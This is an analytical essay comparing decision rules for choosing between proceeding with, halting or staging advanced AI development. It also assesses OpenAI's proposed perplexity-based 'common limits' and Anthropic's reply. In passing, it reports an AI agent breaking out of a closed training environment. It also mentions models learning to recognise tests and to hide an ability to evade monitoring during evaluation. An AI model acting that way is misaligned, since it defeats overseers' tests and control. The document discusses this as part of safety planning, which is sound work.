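Writing down a credence for every assumption helps only if the planner has well-founded credences. Specialists' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction run from about 5% to 70%, and averaging them would add no evidence. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need no credences, the best known of which are maximin and minimax regret. These two rules make different recommendations for the same three AI plans, but neither gives planners a reason to leave out hard worlds where their choice makes a difference.

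### Why give up expected value?

The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he objects to choosing one hypothesis from several that fit the evidence and then predicting as if it were true. Scientists often defend this practice by saying they choose the simplest hypothesis, but Manski knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Someone who plans as if alignment is tractable also chooses one hypothesis from several, on the ground that it is the useful one.

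In a related paper, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain why more data may not help. They ask whether AI will become better than people at handling missing data, not whether anyone should build it. In one large American survey, more than 40% of income data is missing because people don't answer. Researchers often assume that these people earn about the same as similar people who do answer. Without some such assumption, researchers can give only a range for average income, and interviewing more people won't narrow the range if the same share refuse.

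The behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built yet is also a case of missing data. Suppose researchers can test a model in 60% of the kinds of situation it will face, and it behaves well in 95% of those. If they assume nothing about the other 40%, the model's overall rate of good behaviour could be anywhere from 57% (0.6 × 95%) to 97% (57% + 40%). The overall rate is 95% only if the untested situations are like the tested ones, which Hubinger and Pachocki doubt.

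Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity or deep uncertainty. As with the break-even test, though, a range of credences is sometimes enough.

### Three plans in three worlds

The table scores three plans in an easy world, a workable world and a hard world. Alignment is tractable in the first two. "Proceed" means developing very capable AI without planned stops, and "halt" means not developing it. Under the staged plan, development goes ahead in steps and stops if stated safety conditions are not met. The scores are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

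| Plan | Easy world | Workable world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Staged plan | 90 | 65 | 30 |

A planner who ignores the hard world and considers the other two equally likely will choose to proceed, which averages 85, compared with 77.5 for the staged plan and 50 for halting. But with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the three worlds, the staged plan has the highest expected value at 58.5, compared with 51 for proceeding and 48 for halting.

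The planner can use expected value without settling on a credence of exactly 40% in the hard world. If the easy and workable worlds are equally likely, proceeding is best when the credence in the hard world is below 20%, halting is best when it is above about 65%, and the staged plan is best in between. A range of 25% to 60% is therefore precise enough to choose the staged plan. The planner needs another rule only if their range crosses one of the thresholds.

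Before using any rule, Dominitz and Manski would eliminate dominated plans. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. No plan in the table dominates another, because proceeding is best in the easy and workable worlds but worst in the hard one. If the planner deletes the last column, the hard world, proceeding dominates both of its rivals, and expected value, maximin and minimax regret all recommend it. Dominitz and Manski warn more generally that people who consider too few possible worlds will wrongly discard some actions as dominated, while people who include worlds that credible evidence rules out will keep actions they should discard.

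### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book, the planner finds each plan's lowest payoff and chooses the plan whose lowest payoff is highest. Here w(c, s) is the payoff of plan c in world s, and the lowest payoffs are 0 for proceeding, 45 for halting and 30 for the staged plan, so maximin recommends halting.

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and thought that looking only at worst cases was too pessimistic. He suggested looking at regret, the gap between a plan's payoff in a world and the best payoff that any available plan has there. Under this rule, called minimax regret, the planner finds each plan's largest regret and chooses the plan for which it is smallest.

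The best available payoff is 100 in the easy world, 70 in the workable world and 45 in the hard world. A plan's regret in each world is the best available payoff there minus the plan's own payoff.

| Plan | Regret in easy world | Regret in workable world | Regret in hard world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Halt | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Staged plan | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

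The staged plan ranks first under minimax regret by a wide margin because it is close to the best plan in every world, though it is never the best itself. Halting ranks last because it gives up so much if alignment turns out to be easy.

Dominitz and Manski do not rank these rules. They think that when no plan dominates the others, there are more and less reasonable ways to choose but no single best one. A planner who likes the staged plan therefore can't cite minimax regret as independent proof that the plan is right, but can cite it to show that the case for the plan doesn't require exact credences.

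### Worlds where every plan does equally badly

A planner using expected value can leave out the hard worlds when D_H, the average payoff difference there, is 0. Similarly, a planner using minimax regret can leave out any world where every plan has the same payoff, however bad or likely that world is. Each plan's regret there is 0, and because regret is never negative, including that 0 cannot change a plan's largest regret.

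The condition is stricter than the one for expected value, because gains and losses in different hard worlds do not cancel out. Suppose there are two equally likely hard worlds, and plan A does 40 better than plan B in one and 40 worse in the other. D_H is 0, so the two worlds do not affect the expected-value comparison. But each plan has a regret of 40 in one of them, and that may be its largest regret in any world.

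Maximin can fail to distinguish between plans if there is a world where every plan has the same payoff, k. If a plan's lowest payoff in the other worlds is m, its lowest payoff overall is the smaller of m and k. When k is below every plan's m, every plan's lowest payoff is k, so maximin ranks them all equally.

If hard worlds score 0 whatever anyone does, expected value and minimax regret both favour proceeding, but maximin ranks all three options equally. A common fix is to break ties by comparing the next-lowest payoffs, which are 70 for proceeding, 65 for the staged plan and 50 for the halt. Maximin then favours proceeding too. So all three approaches can support the policy of planning on tractable worlds, but only if its main premise, that nothing anyone does changes the score in hard worlds, is true.

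Maximin also depends on how good or bad a world is overall. If every plan scored 60 more in the hard world, proceeding would score 60 there, halting 105 and the staged plan 90. The differences between the plans would not change, so expected value and minimax regret would make the same choices as before. But maximin would now favour the staged plan, whose lowest payoff would be 65, compared with 60 for proceeding and 50 for halting. The hard world would still give proceeding its lowest payoff, but no longer the other two plans.

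### How an option nobody wants can change the choice

Minimax regret has its own peculiarity, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose a government can only proceed or halt. The largest regret is 45 for proceeding and 50 for halting, so the rule recommends proceeding. Now suppose someone proposes a third option, dismantling every factory that makes advanced chips, which would score 80 in the hard world and 0 in the other two.

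| Plan | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three options |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 45 | 80 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 |
| Dismantle the factories | not available | 100 |

Minimax regret doesn't recommend dismantling the factories, but adding that option raises the best possible payoff in the hard world from 45 to 80. This makes the regret from proceeding now much larger there, so the rule recommends the halt instead. If the staged plan is also available, it ties with the halt at a maximum regret of 50. If dismantling the factories scored 81 instead of 80, the halt alone would have the lowest maximum regret.

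Expected value and maximin avoid this dependence on which other options are listed, because they score each plan separately. The dependence is a serious problem in politics, where an official or a campaigner could change the minimax regret recommendation by adding an extreme proposal to a briefing paper. A defender of minimax regret can answer that regret should compare a plan only with options people could really have taken, which rules out impossible proposals.

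People disagree about what is possible. Kokotajlo's team, for example, considers its proposed slowdown possible but unlikely. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so a planner using it can't weight such an option by its likelihood and must either include it or leave it out.

### What does maximin give up?

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only unusual situations. It works best when people have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee, and when the other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner has used these conditions to defend strong precautions against climate change.

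For very capable AI, the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes may well hold, but the condition about gains is doubtful. In the table, halting guarantees 45 but gives up 50 in the easy world and 20 in the workable one. Halting is even harder to defend against the staged plan, because it raises the worst case from 30 to 45 but gives up 40 in the easy world and 15 in the workable one. A person who expects safe AI to cure most diseases can't claim to care little about the difference.

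If people cared little about what they gave up for a precaution, they would hardly need maximin, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe for the price of a meal. The rule matters when precautions are expensive, and then it can lead to strange priorities. A country that spent heavily to remove every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left to address harms that are bad and likely but not catastrophic.

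Economists have also objected that maximin amounts to infinite risk aversion, because it rules out any gamble that lowers the worst outcome, however good the odds. The reply is that someone who has no idea of the odds cannot be turning down a gamble they know to be good. This reply works under complete ignorance, but most people know something about the odds. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of a hard world was below one in a thousand, maximin would still recommend the halt.

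The rule also depends on which disasters the planner thinks of. For example, enforcing a halt might lead to a nuclear war. If the table included a world where it did, with the halt scoring −50 and the other plans scoring more than 30, the staged plan would become the maximin choice. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to realistic threats, but deciding whether a threat is realistic means judging how likely it is.

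A planner can be cautious without giving the worst case all the weight. In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring a plan by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, proceeding scores highest if the worst case gets less than 25% of the weight, the staged plan scores highest between 25% and about 73%, and halting scores highest above that. The weight reflects the planner's attitude to risk, not how likely the planner thinks the worst case is, so it can't be set directly from evidence about alignment.

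*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a similar trade-off for an AI that may be either aligned or trying to do harm. A designer chooses which facts about patients to show the AI, then treats the patients who seem to need treatment based on the AI's report. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment. If the designer shows the AI only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, a hostile AI can cause at most that 1% to be mistreated, so the average value per patient is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the fact separates 25% of patients instead, the range widens to between −0.25 and 0.25.

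In this example, every improvement in the best case makes the worst case worse by the same amount. The designer should therefore show the AI either as much as would be useful or nothing, depending on which case gets more weight. A compromise can be the best choice when the proportion of patients who need treatment is closer to half. The staged plan in the table is also an attractive compromise only because of its particular scores, which are 10 lower in the easy world and 5 lower in the workable one, but 30 higher in the hard one.

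### Plans that are good enough in most worlds

Analysts of long-term policy often use robust satisficing instead, which means setting a standard for an acceptable result and looking for a plan that meets it in as many possible futures as they can. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed methods for doing this with computer models of thousands of futures. With only three worlds, a planner can count by hand. The next table shows the number of worlds in which each plan meets the standard.

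| Acceptable payoff | Proceed | Halt | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The recommendation depends heavily on the standard. If the standard is 40, the halt is the only plan that is acceptable in every case, but if it is 60, the halt isn't acceptable in any of them.

In *Tough Enough?*, the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is a sound rule. One of their worries is that meeting the standard in more worlds may sound good mainly because it suggests a higher probability of an acceptable result, and planners under deep uncertainty are supposed not to have probabilities. But the count depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. At a standard of 40, the halt is acceptable in three worlds out of three and the staged plan in two out of three. If the planner splits the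 hard world into five versions with the same payoffs, the halt is acceptable in seven out of seven and the staged plan in two out of seven, although the planner has no new information. Splitting a world this way doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should settle for a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one by a criterion that rewards robustness. At an acceptability standard of 30, the halt and the staged plan tie, even though the staged plan does 40 better in the easy world and only 15 worse in the hard one. Minimax regret is one way to look for the best plan, and it does not require an acceptability standard.

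### Assuming the worst as a research method

AI safety researchers often assume the worst without following maximin. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris separated several reasons for assuming the worst because he thought people were confusing them with one another.

One of his examples comes from cryptography. People who design codes assume that a spy reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a code that works against a constant spy will also work against an occasional one. If they can't find such a code, they learn that people will have to stop the spy in some other way. Alignment researchers do something similar when they design a training method on the assumption that nobody can see inside a model. They want an alternative in case the tools for looking inside models aren't good enough.

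The worst-case assumption helps researchers choose a problem to work on. It does not imply the kind of advice maximin recommends, such as that nobody should send a message until the perfect code exists. A researcher can assume the worst while designing a method and still support the staged plan, or even proceeding, on expected-value grounds.

The worst case can be a good forecast when an adversary is searching for it. If a misaligned AI is looking for a way past its safeguards, closing 99 of 100 gaps may achieve very little, because the AI will look for the last one. The process that trains the AI is not an adversary, so if half of the systems it might produce are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is about half, and assuming the worst would be too pessimistic. Shlegeris noticed that he had been confusing these two cases.

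Researchers may also focus on bad worlds because their work matters most there. By this reasoning, which is behind the logistic curve, someone who puts the chance of disaster well below 50% should work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and someone who puts it well above 50% should work on worlds that are better than they expect. Optimists who study worst cases and pessimists who assume tractability can therefore be following the same policy for choosing research. Following that policy doesn't show that it is safe to ignore the remaining worlds when deciding whether to build the AI.

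### What does a staged plan need?

The staged plan's score of 30 in the hard world distinguishes it from proceeding. The plan gets that score only if it includes a test that the AI, or the safety work around it, can fail, and if people stop when either one fails.

Let d be the chance that the test detects the danger in a hard world, and let o be the chance that people obey the stop. Assume that stopping in time is as good as having halted from the beginning, which scores 45, and that not stopping is as bad as proceeding, which scores 0. The staged plan then scores 45 × d × o in the hard world. A score of 30 requires d × o to be two thirds, for example with both chances at about 82%. If each is only 50%, the score is 11.25. With credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, that gives the staged plan an expected value of 51, the same as proceeding. If the hard-world score is below 11.25, the plan's delays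 lose more value than its safeguards add, so proceeding has the higher expected value.

Minimax regret is much less demanding. With d × o at only 1%, the staged plan's largest regret is 44.55, still below the 45 for proceeding. The rule would therefore recommend the staged plan even if its test almost never worked. Planners who use the rule to justify a staged plan should check the test's quality separately.

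The test can also raise false alarms. If one turns the staged plan into a permanent halt, the plan's score falls from 90 to 50 in the easy world and from 65 to 50 in the workable one. At the same credences, the plan still has a higher expected score than proceeding as long as false alarms happen in less than about 45% of tractable worlds.

It also matters what the lab does when a test result is unclear. Manski describes how medical researchers often recommend keeping the existing treatment unless a trial shows that the new one has a different effect. A lab could similarly continue unless a test shows danger, or stop unless a test shows safety. Suppose that in hard worlds the test shows danger 40% of the time, gives an unclear result 40% of the time and wrongly shows safety 20% of the time. Then d is 40% if the lab stops only when the test shows danger, and 80% if it also stops when the result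 is unclear. Stopping on unclear results also causes more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if such results are not too common in tractable worlds.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a staged plan for the whole industry. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits" and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. His main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A lower score means better predictions.

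In the central passage, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki says he expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity, the logarithm of this score, reaches about 0.68–0.70. He also expects existing alignment checks to work less well at that point, and models to get better at recognizing tests. If he is right, d will fall just as developers come to depend on it.

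A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, so an unclear result would be a reason to stop.

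The post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since the proposal does include a measurement and a condition for going further. But without an agreed limit and someone to enforce it, nobody can estimate o or yet give the proposal the staged plan's score in hard worlds.

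There is some evidence that a lab will stop. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a closed training environment, which the company says came at "a real competitive cost". But that pause followed a visible incident, and a limit based on perplexity would require a lab to stop when nothing had gone wrong, perhaps while a rival was catching up. OpenAI wants shared rules for this reason. In the hard world, one lab's stop is worth much less than 45 if other labs carry on.

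### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own scores and agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures.

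His main objection is that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

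Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly argues that OpenAI's published perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of the earlier progress but would catch more of today's.

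Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Scores are hard to compare even when no lab is gaming them. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12, but one divides it into 15 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. The second model looks closer to the limit although it is no better. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem but wouldn't prevent deliberate gaming.

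His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly chosen limit could fail to stop a dangerous system and also make alignment harder in worlds where it would otherwise have been workable.

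A limit on perplexity would slow progress by an uncertain amount. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under the limit. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading labs, especially if a limit led them to focus entirely on other methods. But it suggests that the limit would only slow progress, while a staged plan needs a way to stop it.

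According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would keep the loss measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what a safety test should detect, but they may be harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A model that can avoid monitoring might also hide that ability during the test. Perplexity has the advantage that developers measure it before a model has learned to pursue rewards.

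### Making people obey the stop

A lab under competitive pressure may look for ways to continue without openly breaking a rule. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a different limit, on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition of capabilities work that still holds when companies relabel or rearrange their projects to avoid the limit. Counting everything an AI company does would be the most secure option, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore allow some exceptions, and would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI. A planner who fears hard worlds should have the same preference, as long as the exceptions cover the safety work that the next step requires.

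Someone also has to check for breaches. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI. This could make a breach much harder to hide. It would raise o by less if the evaluators could only report that a lab had ignored a failed test, but not stop the lab. The warnings from Anthropic's portfolio approach are likewise useful only if someone acts on them.

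Assuming tractability inside the lab can defeat a staged plan. Suppose the test fails in 80% of hard worlds and 10% of tractable ones. A planner who starts with a credence of 0.4 in the hard world should raise it to about 0.84 after a failure. If the easy and workable worlds are still equally likely, going on then has an expected value of 0.16 × 85, or about 13, compared with about 46 for halting.

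A planner who still assumes that alignment is tractable will compare 85 with 50 and continue. They will treat the failure as a false alarm or a fault that a little more work can fix, because their assumption allows no other explanation. The test then cannot change their decision, no matter how accurate it is. A lab can still use the assumption to choose between experiments, but at each checkpoint it has to drop the assumption or leave the decision to people who never adopted it.
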